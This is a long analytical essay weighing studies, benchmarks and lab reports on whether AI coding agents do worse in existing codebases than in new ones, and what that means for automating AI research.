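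*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) found that, at a robotics company, agents' skill at small, isolated changes did not carry over to larger tasks inside an existing project. The two kinds of task differed in size as well as setting. The developers' inexperience with agents was also a major factor, and the disadvantage in code quality shrank between the first day of the trial and the second.

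### The Stanford study of developers

Another approach is to measure how much AI helps people on each kind of project. This controls for some of the difficulty of old code, because each measurement compares work done with AI to similar work done without it. If old code slows both equally, the gain from AI stays the same.

The best-known figures of this kind come from a Stanford research group. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies, but its comparison of new and existing projects uses a subset of 136 teams at 27 companies.

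The group measured output with a model that imitates expert judgment, rather than by counting lines or pull requests. Ideally, 10 to 15 experts would independently judge each change for its quality, its complexity and how long it would take to write, but that would be too slow for the millions of changes in the companies' code histories. Denisov-Blanch reports a correlation of over 0.85 between the model's judgments and the experts'. The measure also separates useful output from rework, meaning changes to very recent code, which are often repairs. Across all kinds of work, AI raised apparent output by 30% to 40%, but the net gain was only about 15% to 20%.

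| | New projects | Existing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 30–40% gain | 15–20% gain |
| Complex tasks | 10–15% gain | 0–10% gain |

AI helped less on existing projects at both levels of complexity, but the difference was modest. At the midpoints of these ranges, developers with AI produced 1.35 times as much on simple tasks in new projects and 1.175 times as much in existing ones, so the multiplier was about 15% higher in new projects. For complex tasks, which are more relevant to AI research, it was about 7% higher. Complexity made a bigger difference than the age of the project. If the "complex" tasks in existing projects were somewhat more complex than those in new projects, that alone might explain the remaining gap.

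These numbers are rough. Denisov-Blanch calls them "orientative guidelines", and for simple tasks in new projects, one slide gives 30% to 35% while another gives 35% to 40%. The teams were not randomly assigned to new or old projects, so they may have differed in skill, programming language or experience with AI. AI Engineer's *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), a summary of a talk about the study, notes that the talk did not include a full validation of the model and that code histories miss work that leaves no trace in the code. Denisov-Blanch said in the talk that it was still unclear why AI sometimes slowed developers down. A chart showing gains falling steeply as codebases grow to 10 million lines was only an illustration.

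The data also end in the first quarter of 2025, before coding agents came into wide use. They are reasonable evidence of a gap for developers using the assistants of that time, but weak evidence of how well an agent works by itself now.

### METR's trials

METR's randomized trial from early 2025 is not evidence of a gap, though it is easy to mistake for it. Sixteen experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. According to METR's list of likely causes, which Willison reproduced, the projects averaged 10 years old and more than 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

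The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The slowdown was greater on issues the developers knew well.

The trial used the right human standard, engineers who already knew the system, but included no new projects for comparison. AI might have slowed the same people down on new software too, especially since many had little experience with AI coding tools. The trial also used tools from February to June 2025, which are now long out of date.

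METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, less mature and closer to greenfield. They gained less from AI than the developers in the old repositories, though they should have gained more if new code were the main thing that made AI useful. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because the intervals overlap heavily and the two groups may have differed in which tasks they left out.

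METR had to change its design because of those omissions. Developers increasingly refused to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, so the time they recorded for each task was less reliable. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

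METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If most of the tasks developers held back were of that kind, the trial missed much of the benefit.

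METR is considering giving everyone a fixed task instead of letting them choose, which would also let it match new and existing work in advance. Another option is to ask people directly. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might now build an interactive dashboard that wouldn't have been worth the time before. If AI makes new software especially quick to build, people will build more of it, and their average speedup will rise even if AI is no better at changing old systems.

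### One developer in a bank

A case study at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, seems to show that existing systems need not be a major obstacle. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who used four AI agents to build a digital signature service. The bank had planned for four people to do the work in 18 weeks, but the engineer delivered all five features in nine weeks. Reviewers accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes, and the service passed all 113 integration tests.

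The comparison with the bank's earlier work is less clear. The paper reports that effort per unit of complexity fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2 and calls this a 51% reduction, but those figures imply a reduction of about 75%. It also lists the old team's usual pace as four or five features in four periods. At that pace, five features would have taken four or five periods, not six, so the engineer finished 25% to 40% sooner, though with a quarter of the people.

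The engineer was also one of the researchers, and there was no control group. An AI system assigned the complexity scores, which tended to be higher for the visible parts of a program than for equally demanding work that users don't see. The 100% pass rate is partly due to the bank's rule that a feature couldn't go live until its tests passed.

For our purposes, the larger problem is that much of the code was new, even though the project was brownfield in Hopkins and Jenkins's sense. The engineer spent most of the first period creating repositories and setting up infrastructure, and the product was a set of new services that had to connect to the bank's older systems.

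The problems arose where the new code interacted with the old. The instructions most often omitted undocumented behavior in the older systems, and when an agent broke one of these unwritten rules, fixing the code took longer than describing the rule would have. The engineer had four years' experience at the bank and could often recognize such mistakes. So the study shows that agents can be very productive around existing systems when an expert supplies the missing knowledge, but not how they would do without one.

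### Experiments that change only the code

Some recent experiments keep the task the same and vary the code around it, which avoids most of the confounds. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same way, but one was clean and the other messy, with duplicated logic, dead code and very long functions. Three pairs came from private code that the model could not have seen in training. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version, for 660 runs in total.

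On average, the agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean code and 92.1% in the messy code. In the clean code, it processed 7% to 8% less text and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The effect varied a lot between tasks. In one project, splitting two enormous functions into named pieces cut the text the agent read by 35%. In another, a similar cleanup slightly increased it.

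Trivedi and Schmitt found that messy code had no effect on success, even though their employer, SonarSource, sells tools for finding it. But scores above 90% leave little room for a difference to appear, and harder tasks might reveal one. The largest repository had about 137,000 lines. Both versions had working tests, so the experiment shows that messy code alone needn't stop an agent, but it doesn't cover messy code without tests.

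Documentation has had small effects too. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) varied only the project guide that agents received and estimated that this changed correctness by at most 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex. The agents failed because they implemented changes badly, not because they lacked knowledge of the repository. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) tested agents' answers to questions about code with and without its documentation. On questions that depended on the documentation, access to it raised the average score by only 0.07, and agents could infer much of the missing information from the code. However, neither study included facts that exist only in an engineer's memory.

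Whether the existing code works seems to matter more. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* compares agents doing the same task in the developers' code and in code that agents had changed earlier. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often in the code agents had changed. The disadvantage disappeared when that code passed all earlier tests. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also found that agents usually did worse when building on agents' code, with average drops of 8.2% for restructuring and 4.1% for bug fixes.

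There is also evidence that projects affect agents in ways that age and size don't capture. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long agents' pull requests wait before someone merges or closes them. About two-fifths of the variation was between repositories, even after accounting for their size, age and other visible attributes. These differences between repositories were larger for agents than for people working in the same repositories. Waiting time depends on maintainers' habits as well as the quality of the code, so it isn't a measure of difficulty.

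### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares building new software with changing existing software on tasks of equal length, while separately varying what makes existing software hard to change. Such an experiment could start by having the agent write a sales tax calculator as a new program and, separately, add a sales tax to the ten-year-old online shop. The experimenters would adjust the tax rules until each task took a skilled person about four hours. They would then give the agent equally complete instructions for both tasks and grade them on the same number of requirements. They would use private code so that the agent couldn't recall the answer from its training data.

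The experimenters need to define "a skilled person", because the result could depend on the definition. Suppose a change to the shop takes four hours for an engineer who knows the system and twelve for one who doesn't. An agent might do as well on this change as on a twelve-hour new project, but worse than on a four-hour one. There would then be no gap if tasks were matched by the newcomer's time, but a clear gap if they were matched by the time of the shop's own engineer. The second comparison matters more for labs, but the experimenters should time both kinds of engineer, because the difference would show how much of the work is learning the system.

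They would then make eight versions of the shop, covering every combination of old or recent code, full or missing documentation, and strong or weak tests. Documentation and tests are easy to remove. Age is harder to change, because a project's conventions, dependencies and accumulated exceptions all change with it. One option is to use agents to write an alternative history for the same program, as Trivedi and Schmitt did for messy code. The hidden tests used for grading would stay the same in all eight versions, so removing the agent's own tests wouldn't make the grading more lenient.

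If agents did worse only in the versions with weak tests, the second premise would really be a claim about verifiers. If they also did worse in existing code with good tests and documentation, that would be much better evidence that existing code is itself a problem.

The experiment would need roughly 390 separate tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 60% to 50%, or about 95 of each kind for a drop to 40%. Using matched pairs would reduce these numbers. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and EvoCode-Bench has only five migrations.

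*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a trial that Stanford researchers registered in August 2026, has several of the parts needed for this comparison. It randomly assigns 6,806 employees of an IT services firm to work with no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of models including stronger ones. They add features to an internal application whose code has never been online, and hidden tests grade their work. Each person gets some requirements in a formal specification and others through an interview with a non-technical colleague, which tests the effect of unclear instructions. The same models attempt every task without human help. The registration doesn't include results, and all 14 tasks involve the same existing application. The researchers also removed candidate tasks that the best model solved on its first attempt, so the scores will understate how well agents do on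 ordinary changes to that application. A matched set of new programs, chosen in the same way, would have allowed a direct test of the premise.

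## Can agents extend existing research code?

Agents can usually run other people's research code, but they often make mistakes when adding to it. The best published score on RExBench, a test of adding experiments to existing AI research code, is 42%, from a model now about a year old. On two newer tests of repairing or continuing research projects, the best agents complete just under half of the tasks on one and two-thirds on the other.

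Public research code is closer to what labs want to automate than an online shop's code is, though most of it is far smaller than a lab's systems. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) notes that many research tools began as code accompanying a paper, written by small academic teams with little time for testing. Research results also vary by chance. If a researcher changes how a model trains and its accuracy on a 500-question test rises from 70% to 71%, the change may have had no effect, because the standard error of such a score is about two points. An agent therefore can't treat a rise or fall in the score as proof that its code is right or wrong.

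Running the code unchanged is the easiest part. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents reran the original code behind 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the individual tasks right and fixed the code every time it wouldn't run on a new machine. Codex with an older GPT model got 62.1%.

### Adding an experiment to a published paper

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 12 tasks, each an extension of published research, mostly on language models. The agent receives the paper, its code and an expert's instructions for a new experiment. For example, one paper tested whether models could learn invented words from definitions in the prompt. The agent has to change the code so that the experiment gives new meanings to real English words instead. To do this, it must choose both common and rare words and inflect them correctly.

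An expert carried out each experiment first and kept the solution private. The agent succeeds if its code produces the same numbers, however the code is written. Where results vary by chance, Edwards and colleagues ran the expert's version five times with different random seeds and accepted results within two standard deviations of the average. They found no case where judging solutions by their results passed a wrong one or failed a correct one.

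In the main experiment, the best of twelve agents, Claude Sonnet 4 with the OpenHands agent software, succeeded in 33% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, tested later, reached 42%. Much stronger models have come out since. The agents also couldn't run any Python code while they worked, so they couldn't notice even a simple crash. Both facts suggest that today's agents would do considerably better under normal conditions.

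About 70% of Opus 4.5's attempts ran without crashing, but many of these produced wrong numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 made 24 silent errors of this kind, compared with six for the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose code crashed more often. In one task, GPT-5 had to measure the complexity of some programs. It misused a library, and its code recorded a complexity of zero whenever the measurement failed. The experiment then reproduced the original paper's numbers exactly, and a researcher could easily have concluded that complexity made no difference.

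Edwards and colleagues also found that agents failed more often when the expert's solution changed more lines, but that the number of files in the codebase had no significant effect. This is some evidence that larger codebases don't make tasks harder, although 12 codebases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Missing information mattered more, as Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 62% when it got hints about where to find things, such as which function to edit. Telling a model which files to change had barely helped in the small Jenkins experiment, but these hints contained more information and sometimes supplied a value that was hard to find in the paper or the code. When Opus 4.5 also got step-by-step instructions, its average across the 12 tasks fell to 50%. On one task, which was to test a model that handles images as well as text, none of the five attempts ran without hints. All five succeeded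 with hints, but when the step-by-step instructions were added, all five ran and gave wrong results.

### Joining a project halfway through

RExBench is easy to confuse with RE-Bench, an older benchmark from METR. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems in prepared environments, each scored automatically. It compares agents with human experts under time limits, and it does not include the half-finished files and earlier decisions of an ongoing project. A high score on RE-Bench is good evidence that an agent can do short pieces of research engineering, but not that it can work in a lab's existing systems.

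*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) tests the situation that RE-Bench leaves out. Its 75 tasks come from sessions in which researchers worked with an agent on their own projects. For each task, the benchmark restores the project folder to its state just before one of the researcher's requests, including old drafts, failed attempts and misleadingly named files. The agent gets the request and a summary of the earlier requests that still apply. It succeeds only if it passes every item on a checklist, which includes some requirements that a competent researcher would infer without being told.

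One task was to repair the training of a model called CylindFormer. Two attempts got training to run again, and a check for that alone would have accepted both. But only one passed all 20 items. The other passed 16 because it had changed the coordinates, labels and loss calculations required by a reference paper in the folder.

GPT-6.1 Sol completed 66.2% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 56.9%, and none of the other five models completed more than 40%. For three of those five, Lin and colleagues also calculated a score that ignored requirements that came from earlier requests or the project's files.

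| Model | Inherited requirements ignored | All requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | About 69% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | About 69% | 31.6% |
| Kimi K3 | About 69% | 28.4% |

Part of the drop is automatic, since adding items to an all-or-nothing checklist can only lower the score. But the three models scored almost the same on the shorter checklist and up to 11.6 points apart on the full one. Respecting earlier decisions therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, which a test that starts from scratch would not measure.

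The folders contained only 41 files on average, so agents can evidently struggle with inherited constraints even in small projects. Running experiments, which in a lab depends heavily on shared systems, was also one of the three hardest stages of research for every model. However, the benchmark has no matching set of new projects, so it can't measure how much better the agents would have done without inherited constraints.

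Agents also have trouble with more established scientific software. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 119 tasks from 98 repositories in fields such as chemistry and biology. The repositories average about 80,600 lines of code. In one task, the agent must make a program give the same energy for two equivalent descriptions of a crystal. The agent can run some tests, but hidden tests check whether the repair also works at other scales or in other conditions.

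The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, solved fewer than half of these tasks, although the same model solved 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified. These tasks also involved larger changes than SWE-bench Verified, with 118 lines added and 45 deleted on average, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the size of the changes and how much from the difficulty of the science. Xu and colleagues attributed many failures to agents misunderstanding the science, repairing only the visible symptom, or fixing one part of a system and not the others.

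They also removed scientific guidance from 91 of the tasks while leaving the code and tests alone. Relevant guidance raised agents' average scores and reduced computation, but it didn't reliably increase the number of tasks they solved completely. Poorly matched guidance sometimes led an agent to fixate on the wrong idea. Writing down what experts know may therefore help less than hoped unless the agent can check that it has applied the knowledge correctly.

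### Six days on an unpublished question

All of these tests specify the experiment or the repair. In July 2026, a Princeton-led team gave agents only a research question (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a strong unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote.

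Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. The first was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate, without knowing the right answers. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for its own inference, additional GPU credits, a Linux machine and access to the open web.

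The agents did all the engineering for their experiments without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and managed rented GPU machines. When four of the machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The only technical problem people had to solve was a bug in OpenClaw, the software running the agents.

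The original researchers nevertheless rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments and never started again. In the alarm project, the agent discarded six approaches in 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time defending the conclusion that no such alarm could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the project, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

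Kirgis and colleagues describe no codebase that the agents started from. The agents downloaded models and libraries but wrote their experiments themselves, so the engineering was close to greenfield. One agent rewrote a competing method whose code was already public, and Nguyen asked how anyone could know that the rewrite was as good as the original. The work was most like brownfield engineering when the OpenClaw bug wiped the agent's working memory, which happened 14 times in one project and five in the other. Each time, the agent resumed the project from its files, but it had written those files itself within the past few days.

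The result is therefore consistent with the second premise of the bottleneck claim, since agents engineered well in new code, but it doesn't test that premise. It is clearer evidence against the idea that old code is the main obstacle to automating research, because these projects had no old code and poor research judgment still stopped them. If labs need such judgment and agents acquire it only after mastering lab codebases, any brownfield gap will close too early to delay full automation.

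That conclusion needs some caution because the study covers two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results, and stronger models have appeared since. But most of the failures recurred in a repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will come soon. Its essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, leaves open whether frontier progress needs this kind of research or can come from improving things that are easy to measure.

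### Modernizing old scientific software

Agents have had more success with old research code when the goal was to keep its results the same. In July 2026, OpenAI and academic partners published a field report on eight projects, mostly in the life sciences. The teams used Codex, in some cases with Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* gives the main results.

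| Project | What agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cyvcf2 | Replaced the outdated build system of a library that reads genetic data | A single modern system for installing and releasing it |
| hifiasm | Optimized a program that assembles genomes | Nearly 15% less running time |
| HI.SIM | Optimized a library that simulates genetic data | About 31% less running time, same output |
| MHCflurry | Moved about 10,000 lines of an immunology model from TensorFlow to PyTorch | The original project adopted the change |
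| bayesm | Rewrote a statistics package in Rust | 2 to 20 times faster |
| rustar-aligner | Rebuilt STAR, which matches pieces of genetic code to their place in a genome | Same result as STAR for over 99.8% of test reads |
| RustQC | Combined 15 quality-control tools in one program | 15.6 hours cut to 15 minutes on a large dataset |
| HelixForge | Replaced a tool that makes synthetic genomic data with a version for GPUs | About 60 times faster in one test |

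Some of this is demanding brownfield work. STAR has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and many research groups still rely on it even though its developers no longer actively maintain it. The MHCflurry project provides a rare comparison between older and newer models. An attempt at the same move failed in early 2025, which the developer, Sergey Feldman, blames on the models of that time, and the later attempt succeeded.

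Checking became the main work because agents wrote the first version quickly but couldn't reliably tell whether it was scientifically correct. Resolving rare cases and small numerical differences took much longer. In the bayesm package, an agent used the reciprocal of a control parameter, and the output still looked plausible. Another bug in the same package survived tests comparing the new program with the old one. The researchers found it by generating thousands of artificial datasets from known values and checking where each true value fell within the program's range of estimates. The true values should fall evenly across that range if the program is correct, but they clustered at one end.

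Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, built a separate set of tests and never let the models judge their own accuracy. The researcher working on hifiasm prepared the test data before asking the agent to change anything. People also had to decide whether anyone should use the new code. FastQC's author declined to replace the quality-control tool with the Rust version, so the RustQC team added the improvements to the original Java program and got the same threefold speedup. OpenAI warns that mature scientific software has undocumented conventions that a translation of the code doesn't capture.

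These eight cases can't show how often such projects succeed. The participants wrote the accounts afterwards, the report doesn't claim that the cases are representative, and OpenAI sells one of the agents. But a separate project on GAMESS, an old chemistry program, supports the same conclusion. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes agents that converted 12 of its files and did most of the checking themselves. They recorded the old program's output and required the new code to match it bit for bit, and the maintainers' own tests provided a second check. The agents still missed one kind of defect, and their checks couldn't detect another. The paper argues that how much work people can hand over depends on the checks available, and that scientific software has more of these than most people realize.

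Researchers can check a code change by comparing the new output with the old only when the results should stay the same, as when a lab rewrites a data loader in a faster language. Sparse attention is supposed to alter a model's results, so matching the old output would mean the change had no effect. RExBench could grade new experiments only because an expert had already run each of them, and a researcher trying a new idea has no expert's result to compare with.

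## What do the labs report about agents in their own codebases?

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that agents now do much of the engineering in their private codebases. OpenAI's staff find agents especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, which counts against a strong version of the bottleneck claim. But success varies widely by task. OpenAI estimates that from August to mid-October 2026, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Neither company reports separate results for new and existing code.

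### What researchers hand to agents

Until June 2026, the people in OpenAI's research organization worked more hours in total than their agents ran. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's September report, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October these figures had reached $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Some of the increase may come from a shift to more expensive models.

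eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the runtime produces 3.1 times the scientific output. An agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug still adds a workday to the total. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway.

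OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by type, using Epoch AI's six phases of research. It measured each type in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January, research and infrastructure code was the largest category. By August it had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown notably. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. Token counts probably understate planning, since a plan that takes a researcher all week may fill only one page.

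The growth in technical help and monitoring means that agents increasingly work with existing systems. Much of this work is reading code and logs to find out what is wrong, which doesn't require changing a shared system. The figures do include people who change shared systems, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including those who build infrastructure.

### Fewer requests for human help

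The best evidence against the bottleneck claim is that OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less technical help. OpenAI reports that attendance at office hours has fallen and that one team has stopped holding them. Posts have also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support. As far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people.

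A typical question might be why a training job stops as soon as it starts. The cause could be that a colleague renamed a scheduler setting last week and nobody updated the documentation. An engineer on the scheduler team would know this at once. An agent can read the scheduler's recent changes, try the new name and see whether the job starts. The system is private, poorly documented and constantly changing, so if the bottleneck claim is right, agents should do badly here and researchers would have gone back to asking people.

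Troubleshooting is easier than changing the system, though. The researcher finds out within minutes whether the job runs, and a wrong answer affects only that job. An engineer who rewrites part of the scheduler can break everyone's jobs, perhaps in ways that appear only under heavy load. Agents may therefore understand a lab's infrastructure well enough to help its users but not to maintain it.

The decline in posts may also have other causes. Researchers may now ask an agent first out of habit, even when its answers are no better, or the infrastructure may have become easier to use. The hardest questions may still go to people. OpenAI describes the praise for agents' troubleshooting as anecdotal.

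Even so, the change could ease the bottleneck indirectly. If agents answer routine questions, the engineers who know the old code best have more time to change it. The team that gave up its office hours did so to spend more time improving its systems.

In one reported case, an agent went further and repaired a broken pipeline. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the example, which comes from Anthropic. Claude found the fault, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repaired version. This is brownfield work in which a person was needed only for the final decision, but it is a single case that Anthropic chose to describe.

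### How often agents succeed, and how often people step in

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

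The September report doesn't distinguish between kinds of intervention. The researcher might have told the agent about an undocumented rule, which would support the bottleneck claim. But the researcher might also have changed the goal, corrected a poor choice of experiment or told the agent to keep going.

OpenAI published new estimates in November, in *The jagged frontier*. These count a task as a success only if nobody intervened.

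| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails to finish a task alone may still finish it with some help. If people had still intervened in half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, agents would have completed about 70% of all tasks of that length, with or without help. The true share is probably lower, because researchers presumably intervene less as agents improve. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so combining their figures gives only a rough estimate.

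The rise since March doesn't come entirely from better agents. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed, according to EconoTimes. In a hypothetical example, if agents' success rates stayed at 60% on tasks with good tests and 10% on tasks without them, increasing the share of delegated tasks with good tests from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%.

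Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, and the tasks may instead have become harder. The September report found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on. If they also delegated harder tasks within each time range, the figures understate how much agents improved.

The Rundown AI reports a survey of 101 people at OpenAI in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, that answer implies that six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, so agents multiply a team's output by about 1.7 or more. The question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. But researchers at a lab spend much of their time working with its existing systems, and they probably wouldn't make that trade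 if agents were useless there.

The researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment and what they called "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. Agents tend to do worse in code that earlier agents have changed, so a lab that merges large amounts of poor code may be creating difficult brownfield work for its next generation of agents.

### Why is the success rate for serving code so low?

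The bottleneck claim seems most plausible for code that runs and serves finished models, because that code must fit systems already in use and match the training code exactly. The 25% success rate, compared with 79% for monitoring, could therefore be read as a measure of how badly agents do in old code.

Task length could explain the whole difference. In October, agents' success rate was 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so doubling the length cut the odds of success by about 37%. The table applies the same cut to other lengths.

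| Human time | Success without help | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 minutes | 77% | Calculated |
| 30–60 minutes | 68% | Calculated |
| 1–2 hours | 57% | Calculated |
| 2–4 hours | 46% | Reported |
| 4–8 hours | 35% | Reported |
| 8–16 hours | 25% | Calculated |

If a person would typically need 15 to 30 minutes to check on a training run and one or two working days to change the serving code, both of which are plausible, we'd expect rates close to 79% and 25% respectively, regardless of the code's age. The calculation is crude because it extends a trend from only two points, and because the rates for monitoring and serving cover August 1 to October 18 while the rates by task length are for October.

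The two jobs also differ in how easy it is to succeed by chance. Most checks on a healthy training run should find nothing wrong. If only one check in ten had a problem to find, an agent that always reported no problem would be right 90% of the time. An agent can't write working serving code by always giving the same answer.

Performance requirements are another likely cause. A lab serves its models to so many users that a small slowdown can cost a lot of money. A change that gives correct answers may still fail because it takes too long or uses too much memory. Researchers had doubts about automating performance engineering in 2024, and Greenblatt's agents later made only slow progress on AI research code that people had already optimized. Such code is hard to improve regardless of its age.

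Hidden constraints may well contribute too. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make the serving code support sparse attention. The agent may not know that another team's program reads the model's stored intermediate results, or that some older chips need a different version of the attention routine. But an engineer can check the serving code by giving it and the training code the same text and comparing the outputs, and can easily measure its speed. If agents fail despite these checks, the difficulty may lie more in the engineering than in hidden constraints.

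Agents do well at monitoring, which takes place in the same private infrastructure, so unfamiliarity with a lab's systems alone is unlikely to be what holds them back. The 25% is consistent with a brownfield gap, but I would expect a similar figure if agents found long, performance-critical tasks difficult. Some of the serving work may also be new code, such as a fast routine for a new type of chip, so the category may not be purely brownfield.

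### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its own account of AI building AI in June 2026. The press coverage focused on how much of the company's code its models write, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

Either share could come with a large gain in productivity or none. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 10 and let Claude write the other 90. Claude's share would be 90%, but the total would still be 100 lines. If the engineer still wrote 100 lines and Claude added 900, the share would be the same and the output ten times as large.

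Anthropic's staff now merge more than ten times as many changes a day as they used to. The increase per engineer must be smaller, because the company has also hired many people. The extra code may also be less valuable. One guess, in a Redwood Research post, is that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. For example, an engineer might ask for a chart-drawing tool that saves ten minutes and never use it again.

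The Next Web reports that Anthropic now sees human review as the constraint and describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became ten times faster, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times faster.

Review could be slow simply because there is so much code to read, but a lab would also notice a brownfield problem there. A reviewer can approve a new plotting script at a glance, while a change to the checkpoint format requires someone who knows what else reads the files. If reviewers spend most of their time on changes like the second, then existing code is slowing Anthropic down even though Claude writes most of the changes. Separate figures for review time on new and existing code would show whether this is happening.

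#### The research automation index

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs measure how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the labs divide their computing power. It presents these measurements as a way to let the public see what is happening inside the labs.

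The first measure uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The examples below apply the scale to the task of enabling a training run to restart on fewer chips.

| Level | Role of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer does all of the work. |
| AL1–AL3 | Assistance, rising to collaboration | An engineer asks Claude to explain the file format, or the two write the change together. |
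| AL4 | AI leads | An engineer asks for the feature, Claude does most of the work, and the engineer supervises. |
| AL5 | Full autonomy | Claude carries out the job with no human involvement. |

Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was rated as collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings.

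The rise from under 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. A task moves from collaboration to AI-led when the agent crosses a threshold, so many tasks can move at about the same time after months of gradual improvement. It may still be a real change in how people work, because an engineer who only supervises can run several such tasks at once, which is much harder when the engineer and the agent write the code together.

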